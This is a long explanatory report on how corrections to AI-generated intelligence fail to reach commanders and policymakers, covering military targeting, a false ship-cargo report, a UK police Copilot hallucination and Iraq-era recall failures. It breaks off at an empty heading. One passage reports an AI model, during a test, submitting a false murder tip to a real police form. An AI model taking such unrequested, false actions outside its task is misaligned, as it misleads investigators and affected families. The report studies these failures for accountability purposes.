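# How corrections to AI-generated intelligence fail to reach commanders and policymakers

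## How machine-made intelligence reaches a decision, and how a correction must follow it

Armed forces and governments use software to produce a growing share of their intelligence, the information that analysts gather and interpret to help a commander or an official decide. For example, a computer-vision model marks a vehicle in a satellite image, or a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, summarizes a stack of documents in a paragraph. Other people then read the results and act on them. Some of these results are wrong, and when somebody notices an error, a correction has to reach everyone who relies on the result before they act.

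In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at a special operations command had put the report together with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on anonymous sources. According to the longer extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air when officials investigated the report and found out how the analyst had made it. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated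 information* notes that CNN never learned what the cargo was.

The correction reached the people running the operation just in time to prevent the boarding. But the report had circulated well beyond them, and press accounts mention no correction sent to its other readers. One may well have gone out on classified channels. If none did, an analyst who filed the report in the spring could still have that ship on record as a nuclear smuggler.

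The report on the ship was a machine-produced assessment, meaning a detection, judgement, summary or report that software generates wholly or partly and that someone passes on as intelligence. In this case, the chatbot's output reached readers through a human analyst, and officials discovered the chatbot's part only when they went looking. The person, agency or system that issues an assessment is its originator and is responsible for correcting it. A correction is any later message that should change how people use the assessment. The table below lists the four kinds of correction, and its last column uses invented wording to show how each might have read for the ship.

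| Kind of correction | What it tells the reader | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (or retraction) | The originator has withdrawn the product; stop relying on it | "Disregard the report on this vessel." |
| Revision | Part of the product has changed; the rest stands | "Vessel and route as reported. The cargo is not nuclear-related." |
| Caveat | The assessment carries doubt, dissent or thin sourcing | "A chatbot identified the cargo. Nobody has checked it." |
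| Staleness warning | The information behind the record is old; check it again | "The cargo data predates the last port call." |

Recalls, caveats and staleness warnings fail in different ways. A recall has to reach every copy of a product, including copies the originator may have lost track of. A caveat usually goes out with the assessment, so it reaches the first readers, but anyone who later shortens the text may cut it. A staleness warning is the easiest to put off, because the old record may still be right.

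### From sensor to decision

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, shows the route an assessment takes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. Much of what outsiders know about how it works comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington research centre. The explainer draws on Palantir documents, public demonstrations and Katrina Manson's book on the project.

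Machine-made intelligence starts with sensor data and reports, including drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and documents. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

Software makes the first judgement. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, runs the computer-vision work. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described the process in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. People label objects in images, and the labelled images are used to build a model. The model then processes new images and produces detections, each a claim that a certain kind of object is present. Whitworth added that a detection is of little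 use unless the analyst also knows precisely where on Earth the object is. So even the simplest machine-produced assessment contains two claims, what the object is and where it is, and either can be wrong. An assessment that is right on both can still mislead, for example if a correctly located building is now used for something else.

Copies start to multiply at this point, before any analyst has written anything. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page reports that Maven has generated millions of data labels and that its detections feed "multiple other platforms". An NGA analyst who later finds that a model has been mistaking one kind of truck for another must consider all of those platforms when correcting the error.

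A former Maven technology chief at NGA told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, look for patterns across time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. According to CSIS, Palantir's documents list separate tools for analysing documents that users upload, building assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and writing functions that run on a language model. These tools produce derived products, meaning later reports, briefings, target records or model outputs that rest on an earlier assessment. A pattern that a model finds across a thousand detections inherits the errors in those detections, and the model's output may not show which detections the pattern is based on.

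Maven then brings everything together on one map. It draws a yellow box around a potential target in a live video feed and shows the target beside friendly forces, available weapons and other intelligence. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes carried printouts between terminals. Combining the data saves them that work but makes circular reporting harder to spot. Circular reporting occurs when information from one source arrives by several routes and people count it as independent confirmation. Two matching symbols on the map may come from two sensors that detected the same thing or from a single bad record.

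An analyst reviews the machine's label and accepts or rejects it through an interface that makes this quick. An accepted label then becomes an entry on a target list or a line in a briefing. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Maven then proposes which unit should strike a chosen target, with what munitions and by what approach, and users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. After the strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list, all within minutes. An error that nobody corrects in one round can therefore affect the next.

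The software proposes targets, but under US targeting doctrine a military commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes a further, optional check called target vetting, in which staff test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone started it before the strikes on Iran.

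Analysts disagree about how much human review is worth under pressure. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it offers are about speed and staffing. It reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024 an Army corps using Maven matched, with roughly 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become a formality because people trust the machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Small teams also make corrections more dependent on the record, because a group of 20 is less likely than one of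 2,000 to include someone who remembers hearing that a target was doubtful.

### How widely the system is used

The campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and more than 1,500 air defence targets. That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) that 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning they appeared once aircraft were in the air. For those targets, detection, decision and any correction all have to happen within a single flight.

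Neither count separates the targets that software proposed from those that people found by other means. At a conference in September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike all 13,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). "Helping" could mean anything from nominating a target to displaying it on a map, so 13,000 is best read as an upper limit on the number of targets that software proposed.

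The number of Maven users is clearer. It rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told the same conference. Every regional command was using Maven by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems, according to the AI chief quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). This consolidation should make corrections easier, since only one system needs updating instead of several, but it also means that an uncorrected error appears on every user's screen.

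In a memo of 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own permanent budget line, by the end of September. The memo, obtained by DefenseScoop for *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), also moved the running of the platform from NGA to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.) NGA appears to keep its own Maven work on imagery, so a correction would have to pass from the organisation that makes the detections to the one that runs the screen on which commanders see them. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the change to watch for is Maven going from producing targets for humans to review to being a place where the targeting itself is done. That change would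 remove one of the natural places to catch a late correction.

The language models inside Maven are changing too. Anthropic's Claude powered these functions until spring 2026. Anthropic then refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move off Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS could not establish which would run in Maven. Replacing a model does not withdraw its summaries and target rankings, which stay in the files under whatever name the user gave them.

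Outside Maven, the use of language models is broader and looser. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at all classification levels. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach and would "course correct" as it went. That position is defensible for an agency that fears falling behind, but it depends heavily on corrections reaching the people who need them.

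CSIS lists NATO members among Maven's users but does not detail how they use its language-model tools. It also describes a feature that uses a language model to help decide what the United States may share with foreign partners, then automatically sends the releasable products to their networks. A recall would have to reach the same partners, but the description does not cover recalls.

### Two chains

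An assessment can reach decision-makers through two chains. The command chain runs from sensors and analysts to a commander who can order the use of force. The policy chain runs from analysts to ministers, officials or public bodies that make non-military decisions.

A correction may have only minutes to get through the command chain, and an incident that did not involve AI shows how that time can be lost. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in the Red Sea area after identifying it as an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy's investigation, quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, found that the carrier strike group's first sign of trouble came at 11:25, when its legal adviser noticed friendly markings on a track that others had taken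 for a missile. Someone then said over the radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of possible friendly fire spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. People had the correction but lacked an order from someone entitled to stop the firing. Only a few people in a command chain can stop an action, so a correction fails if it reaches only the others.

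One advantage of the command chain is that many of its users look at the same record. Maven's screens share what Palantir calls a "live, synchronized view" of the battlefield, so a change to the underlying entry should appear on all of them at once. Screens and databases that do not draw on that entry will still contain the old information.

In the policy chain, intelligence is copied from one text to another over days or months. An analyst's report becomes a paragraph in a summary, then a bullet in a minister's briefing, then perhaps a sentence in a speech. Each document has a separate author, and no central record updates them. No order can stop people believing a faulty report the way a cease-fire order stops an attack. A minister can reverse a decision, but first somebody has to connect it with the faulty report, which may be several rewrites back. *AI and expertise*, Martin's article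 for the CIA's in-house journal, defines intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service, because a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations. Policymakers therefore cannot check the intelligence themselves and depend on the service to tell them when it was wrong.

Both chains can reach leaders who are deciding about war. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that AI in the sensors and intelligence systems upstream of nuclear command may give leaders false confidence in what they are told, even if no AI is involved in the launch decision itself. The report on the Chinese ship had features of both chains, since it spread as a text, as policy papers do, and then set off a military operation on a military timetable.

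### What has to go right

Whichever chain it follows, a correction has to pass seven stages.

1. Somebody finds the error, and the originator admits it.
2. A notice goes out, and the people who received the original see it.
3. Somebody changes the authoritative database, the record that users must act from whatever other systems may show. Before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, an analyst's note about the site never got that far.
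4. People redo the conclusions that rested on the error, including those stored in or generated by AI systems.
5. The doubt survives summary, so that a caveat or a "machine-generated" label is still there when a busy reader sees the shortened version.
6. The decision-maker believes the correction and changes course.
7. All this happens in time. The correction delay, which runs from the first sign of an error to the moment the decision-maker learns of it, has to be shorter than the time left before the action.

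A correction passes through the stages in series, so a failure at one can be enough to stop it, and a process that does fairly well at each stage can still fail often overall. Some corrections skip a stage. The officials who looked into the ship report, for example, were close enough to the operation to stop it without waiting for a notice or a database entry. That was lucky, and it helped only the people in their part of the chain.

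The evidence for the seven stages is uneven. Few public cases involve an assessment written by AI, and the ship case rests on anonymous sources speaking to one news organisation. Most of the other evidence comes from false alarms in missile-warning systems, official inquiries into intelligence failures, strikes on the wrong target, and experiments in which people or language models receive a claim and then its correction. The older cases apply best to organisational failures, since a recall notice can go unread or a database can go without an update whether a person or a model wrote the original report. They apply less well to the first stage. An investigator can ask a human analyst why she thought the cargo was nuclear and expect an answer that bears some relation to how she reached that judgment, whereas a chatbot will produce a plausible reason whether or not it played any part in the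 original output. The fourth stage has the least precedent, because no earlier inquiry had to deal with software that could reread a withdrawn report and write a new one from it.

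## Finding and admitting that an AI-written assessment is wrong

A correction starts when somebody notices an error, and it rarely spreads far until the originator admits the mistake. Both steps are harder when AI wrote the assessment. False statements in it read as fluently as true ones, and the people who pass it on may not know, or may not say, that AI wrote it. By the time anyone objects, the originator has often defended the assessment in public.

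The fullest public record of such an error being found and admitted comes from Birmingham, England, where police gave a public body false information from an AI tool before a football match. The case belongs to the policy chain, and the material was mostly unclassified. It shows in detail how an organisation resists admitting an error, but it is a weaker guide to how errors in secret assessments are found, because this one could be checked against public football results.

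### A match that never took place

In September 2025 West Midlands Police were preparing for the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. An intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom. Its answer was a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs have never played each other.

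Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, described in a letter to MPs how the answer spread. The manager emailed it the same day to the silver commander, who plans the tactics of a British police operation, and it went into the commander's plan. The manager then presented it at a meeting of the gold command, which sets the strategy. In October it appeared in a written report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises Birmingham City Council on safety at matches.

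Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, read the passage from the police report aloud to MPs, according to the UK Parliament transcript. It named the opponent, the competition and the date, and said this was Maccabi's last competitive appearance in the UK. Mann said West Ham did play that day, but against Olympiacos of Greece. Anyone who checked only whether West Ham had a match on that date would have found one. Of Maccabi, he said, "I think Tel Aviv were playing a Ukrainian team somewhere." By saying "I think", Mann showed that he was unsure of that part of his answer, while the police passage gave no sign of which of its claims were uncertain.

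The timeline below counts days from the decision to ban Maccabi's supporters. Its dates come mainly from Guildford and two inquiries. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) is the chief inspector of constabulary's report to the Home Secretary, and *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) is the report of the MPs who questioned the force.

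| Date | Event | Days from the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | Copilot produces the false match; the silver commander receives it | −41 |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager briefs it to the gold meeting | −29 |
| 10 October | The gold commander sends the advisory group claims about Maccabi fans in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search | −6 |
| 16 October | The advisory group advises Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets | 0 |
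| 24 October | The group reconsiders, with a police report that includes the false match; the ban stands | 8 |
| 6 November | The match takes place without away supporters | 21 |
| 23 November | The Sunday Times reports that Dutch police dispute parts of the intelligence | 38 |
| 1 December | Mann tells MPs that the West Ham match never happened; Guildford concedes this but denies an AI search | 46 |
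| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI | 82 |
| 9 January | Guildford learns about Copilot | 85 |
| 12 January | Guildford writes to the MPs, naming Copilot | 88 |
| 14 January | Cooke sends the inspectorate's preliminary findings to the Home Secretary | 90 |
| 22 February | MPs report that Copilot also supplied some of the claims about Amsterdam | 129 |

The written correction therefore came 88 days after the decision and 67 days after the match. The force had conceded 46 days after the decision that its reference to a West Ham match was false, but that was 25 days after the match supporters had wanted to attend. The correction delay is shorter. If the first sign of an error was the hearing on 1 December, the force took another 42 days to name the cause, and by then the advisory group had nothing left to decide.

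### How much the false match weighed

Cooke's findings do not support the headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, which puts that error "behind" the ban. The false match is one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the silver commander's report of 24 October, which was written after the advisory group had made its decision. Inspectors reviewed recordings of the two oral briefings given before the decision and found the briefings largely accurate. The false match was not in the briefing of 16 October.

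The police based their advice on the risk of widespread protest as well as football violence. Their view of events in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax, tipped them towards a ban, but their written account of those events was badly exaggerated. They reported that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors that one person had gone into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke put the exaggeration down to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

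The false match could still have influenced the ban. The silver commander had known of it since September, and Cooke assumed that the commanders had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. The advisory group also used the report of 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", with 13 days left before the actual match. The police complaints watchdog, the IOPC, says that report "underpinned" the ban, but it can have underpinned only the decision to keep the ban.

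The passage described no violence by Maccabi's fans at West Ham, so it more likely did harm by displacing evidence from real matches. Those matches could have shown the planners directly how the fans behaved in England. Mann told MPs that Maccabi's last match in England had been against Chelsea, that about 3,000 of its supporters had come, and that London's Metropolitan Police would have a report on it. Before that, the club had played at Stoke. A call to the Metropolitan Police would have exposed the error, and Mann pointed out that a force that believed the West Ham match had taken place should have asked them how it went.

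AI contributed more than one football result, though nobody outside the inquiries can measure how much. The Home Affairs Committee concluded from confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of the information in the gold commander's letter of 10 October came from an AI search, so AI-generated material reached the advisory group before it decided. Other mistakes were human, such as the report's figure of 5,000 Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

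Removing the West Ham match alone would probably not have saved the supporters' tickets. Removing everything that came from Copilot might have weakened the case for the ban more, but the other grounds, including the risk of protest, would have remained.

### Why the force denied using AI

At the hearing on 1 December, the MP Paul Kohler guessed that somebody had run an AI search, found a mention of West Ham and "just whacked it into" the report. Guildford denied this. According to The JC, he blamed "social media scraping", described the match as one element in a document of eight or nine pages, and stood by the document's "key tenets".

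On 6 January the explanation changed. Guildford said officers had found nothing in the football intelligence system and had "basically Googled" the last match. JOE reports that the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, then asked whether he meant Google's AI function. Guildford replied that, as far as he had been told, it was just a Google search. An officer had run one, so the account was incomplete rather than made up. Bradley's question was still a good one, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their links, and someone who reads one may honestly report having "Googled it".

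The MPs accepted that Guildford had not misled them on purpose, having seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him about it at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised the chief constable for "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since he had faced the same question five weeks earlier. The correction had still not spread through the force when the inspectors carried out their interviews. Guildford told them that the force had used no AI for the report, while another interviewee said that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a falsehood that a model presents as fact.

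The cause of an error tells people where else to look for errors. A careless reading of social media affects one fact, whereas a false answer from Copilot casts doubt on all its other answers. By blaming scraping and then Google, the force could issue what amounted to a revision, dropping one match and vouching for the rest, when a recall was needed. The rest contained more material from Copilot, which the public learned about only on 22 February, 41 days after Guildford's letter.

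The missing information also made it harder to settle a separate dispute over the Amsterdam claims. When Dutch police challenged them, Guildford defended the officer who had spoken to the Dutch and suggested that politicians had pressed the Dutch to change their story. That officer had typed up his handwritten notes of the conversation and thrown them away, so nobody could check the typed version against them. Cooke found it unsurprising that the Dutch did not recognise parts of the report, since it drew on several sources. Once Copilot turned out to be one of those sources, a simpler possible explanation was that the Dutch may never have said some of what the report contained.

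On 24 November, the policing minister wrote to West Midlands Police to ask where its intelligence had come from and how confident it was in it (Jones, 2025). These were the right questions, but an organisation can answer them about a chatbot only if someone kept a record of the query. An armed force could find that record quickly if its analysts work inside a logged system. If they paste in text from an outside chatbot, it has to rely on them to admit it, as West Midlands Police had to.

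### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Some delays have causes other than embarrassment. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was taking a test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing, although it had none.

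Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know Claude had submitted a false tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, two days before the company published the incident in a report on unintended actions by its models. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the force's anger at hearing nothing for months. The police spoke of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. Anthropic notified them 81 days after the tip was submitted.

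No detective had acted on the tip. The police found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. It was right that the tip went no further, but this was not because anyone had recognised it as the work of an AI model. Had it reached investigators, they could have spent those 81 days on a false lead, and a murdered person's family might have heard there was news.

Anthropic was more forthcoming than West Midlands Police. It had no assessment to defend, and it notified every government agency affected by its models' actions. There was still a long delay, because only Anthropic had the records that could connect the form to a test, and it first had to find the incident in them. A tip is also raw information that no analyst has yet judged. Intelligence agencies collect a lot of such material from public websites, where a false item may come from a company that does not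 know it produced one.

### Invented references in an Australian review

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The review examined the partly automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that do not exist, including a book attributed to a Sydney law professor on a subject outside her field. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

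The Australian Financial Review reported the problem in August. In early October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The correction took about three months and did not change any recommendations. The department said the substance of the review stood.

That may be so, since Deloitte had also examined the system itself, and its finding about faulty software could still be right even if a footnote was false. Rudge was not persuaded. He pointed out that several new references had sometimes replaced a single invented one, which suggested to him that the original claim had never rested on a particular source. This makes AI-written text harder to correct. When a human author withdraws a source, readers can ask which conclusions depended on it. If a model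 wrote the claim first and then added a reference to match, the reference can be removed without changing anything else, and readers learn little about whether the claim is true.

### Who caught the errors, and when

Defenders of these tools can reply, with some justification, that ordinary scrutiny caught all of these errors and that people invent things too. Nobody needed special software to discover that the West Ham match and the book were invented. Mann follows football closely and had attended the Chelsea match, and Rudge knew his colleague's work. Reporters at The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about the claims attributed to them. Harris (2026), in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, notes that Sky News also found discrepancies in how the force had presented the Dutch evidence.

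But almost all of these people were outsiders. The people whose job it was to check had already let the false match through. It went uncorrected in the silver commander's plan and at the gold meeting. The national football policing unit's peer review was dated 21 October, and the false match was still in the report that the force finished two days later. The advisory group did not catch it. The elected police commissioner, who had reviewed documents from the force, wrote to MPs on 20 November without raising any concern about the evidence. Cooke found that some of the report's contents had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. The Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2026) records that Guildford told the January hearing that the force had not gone back to check everything its officers had told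 the advisory group.

The scrutiny that worked was also unusual. The prime minister had condemned the ban, somebody had leaked the police report to the press, and MPs held two hearings. The inspectors gathered about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Even so, the first public correction came after the match. A classified assessment would normally have far fewer outside readers, and they could not look up a ship's cargo as they can a football score. Officials did catch the error in the report on the Chinese ship in time, but they had a pressing reason to examine it because a boarding was imminent. They have no such reason to examine an assessment filed as background.

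Known cases are also a poor guide to how often scrutiny succeeds, because they exclude errors that nobody caught.

The person who ran the query was best placed to catch the West Ham error, on the day the result came back. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating a staff member for possible gross misconduct, over an allegation that they took inaccurate information from AI searches and failed to keep it out of briefings. It has made no finding. The force has blocked all access to Copilot, according to LBC. Both responses are understandable after such a public failure, and the threat of discipline may make staff check more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to stay silent. An employee who now finds a chatbot's mistake in an old briefing would have to admit to using a tool that the force has since banned, while a colleague's career is at stake over a similar mistake.

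## Recall notices and why recipients miss them

Once an originator accepts that an assessment is wrong, it has to tell the people who received it. West Midlands Police did so in a letter to MPs. Intelligence services have a formal procedure called the recall notice. Much like a car recall, it identifies the faulty report and goes to every recipient on record, but it may not reach people who got the report second-hand.

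The best-documented failures of this procedure come from the years around the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They involved human informants and typed reports, not AI, so they are only a partial guide to software that produces thousands of judgements a day.

### What a US notice contains

In August 2005 John Negroponte, the first US director of national intelligence, signed a memorandum on how agencies should revise and recall their products. In 2020 the director's office (ODNI) replaced it with policy memorandum ICPM 2020-200-01, *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products*, which allows five kinds of notice.

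| Term | When an agency uses it | Examples in the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative revision | A change that leaves the substance alone | Misspellings, added recipients |
| Substantive revision | A change of substance that does not invalidate the product | Dropped sentences, inaccurate paragraphs |
| Administrative recall | Withdrawal for a technical, legal or policy reason | Exposure of a source, wrong classification |
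| Substantive recall | Withdrawal over significant concerns about accuracy, the source or the analysis | None |
| FISA-compliance recall | Withdrawal to comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | None |

The subject line of a notice has to open with the recall term, followed by as much of the original title as possible. A notice about the Chinese ship would have begun "Substantive recall". Agencies may no longer head a notice "cancellation", "correction", "reissue", "burn notice" or "fabrication notice". Burn notices and fabrication notices traditionally warned readers about a source. Under the current rules, every notice concerns a product, and each product needs a separate notice.

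The agency sends the notice to everyone who received the original. The notice gives the original's title, date and, where possible, serial number. It also has to state the reason for the notice, what recipients should do and whom to contact. Much of this dates from the 2005 Negroponte memorandum. ODNI's *Revision Recall*, a specification for writing notices in a format that software can read, lists the memorandum's requirements as the title, the type of notice, its date, the reason and any action. The specification's latest public version dates from November 2021 and was revised in May 2022.

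If a machine-readable notice carries the same number as the stored report, software can flag the report even if nobody has read the notice. But the specification covers only the format, so an agency could follow it exactly and still keep its old reports in a system that never checks for recalls.

The duties of recipients are less definite. After a FISA recall, they must remove the product and prevent its further use. After a substantive recall, they do whatever the notice asks, so the instruction for a false report may be weaker than the one for an accurate report that broke surveillance law. An agency that has used the recalled product in its own work must also be able to identify quickly which of its products incorporate, repeat or rely on it, and must promptly warn their readers. The memorandum does not expressly require the agency to rewrite those products, though leaving them unchanged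 after warning readers would be awkward.

These duties fall on intelligence agencies. The memorandum does not require an official who has copied a sentence into a minister's speech to go back and find it. Readers need not acknowledge a notice, so the sender may never learn who has seen it. The only deadline is "promptly". The memorandum also directs agencies to help ODNI build a definitive database where users can check whether a product still stands. The database would help readers who already doubt a report, but few people look up a report they trust.

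### The defector whose claim came back

A notice from 2002 helps explain the ban on the title "fabrication notice". That February the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), questioned a defector. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, had put him forward. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he was making it up, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice. Senior policymakers heard that he was unreliable.

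In July 2002 his claim reappeared in finished intelligence. It went into the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on it in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, nine months after the notice.

The presidential WMD Commission (2005) explains in *Case Study* that Defense HUMINT had warned people about the man but had not recalled his report or attached the warning to it electronically. The report therefore looked ordinary to an analyst who opened the file. To avoid using it, she had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same source, which the text of a report does not always make obvious.

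A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the notice attended the meetings on 2 and 3 February where officials checked Powell's draft, but he raised no objection. He later explained that he had not realised the information came from the defector.

The commission thought this man and another source linked to the exile group had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments. The case therefore explains little about why the United States went to war, but it is very good evidence of how a notice can fail even after it is sent. The current rules deal with much of the problem by requiring a notice for each product. They also call for an electronic link to the original "whenever possible", which gives agencies with older systems some leeway to omit it.

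Another asylum seeker reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for biological weapons, then retracted the claim in October 2003. Defense HUMINT issued a new report containing his denial, but nobody had recalled or corrected the first one by the time the commission reported in March 2005. Someone searching the files could find either report, depending on the search.

### Four years of doubt about Curveball

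The defector had seemed useful because he appeared to confirm a much more important source, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, which issued almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The reports described mobile plants for making biological weapons and were the main basis for the agencies' judgement, in October 2002, that Iraq had such weapons.

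The agencies recalled his reporting in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion. Until then there was no recall for anyone to miss, though there were plenty of doubts:

- **May 2000:** A Pentagon official on loan to the CIA met Curveball and came away worried. He had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had told the Americans that he spoke none.
- **2001:** The handlers reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his mobile trailers supposedly took.
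- **April 2002:** A second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of what he said.
- **Autumn 2002:** A representative of the handling service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. He added that his service would deny this in public.

Part of the problem was that Defense HUMINT, which had issued the reports, did not think it was its job to find out whether they needed recalling. It saw itself as a mere "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether Curveball was credible. The analysts could judge whether his story was detailed and technically plausible, and it was, but neither group vetted the man himself.

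The division chief passed on the doubt about Curveball that he had heard at lunch, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that the case rested on other sources too. He didn't know how much depended on Curveball, and the people who did know mostly believed Curveball. At a heated meeting on 19 December 2002, a CIA group chief argued against relying on Curveball, but the summary written the next day began with the reasons to believe him.

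Accounts still differ on whether the doubts reached the top of the CIA. The division chief told the WMD Commission that he had warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and had mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, by phone the night before Powell's speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, though perhaps not in detail. It found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell, who was spending days trying to cut weak material from the speech.

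The recall was slow even after the war. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts working in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's reporting was "all false". Managers waited about seven more months, partly to let the search for weapons finish and partly because they hoped to question him themselves. Some analysts also blamed worries about how a retreat would look to the agency's leadership. There was a case for waiting, since recalling a source and then reinstating him would have caused confusion. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, which settled the matter. But a substantive recall now requires only "significant concerns" rather than proof. Under that standard, the agencies could have acted by October 2003, and arguably before Powell spoke.

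### A British notice that missed the prime minister

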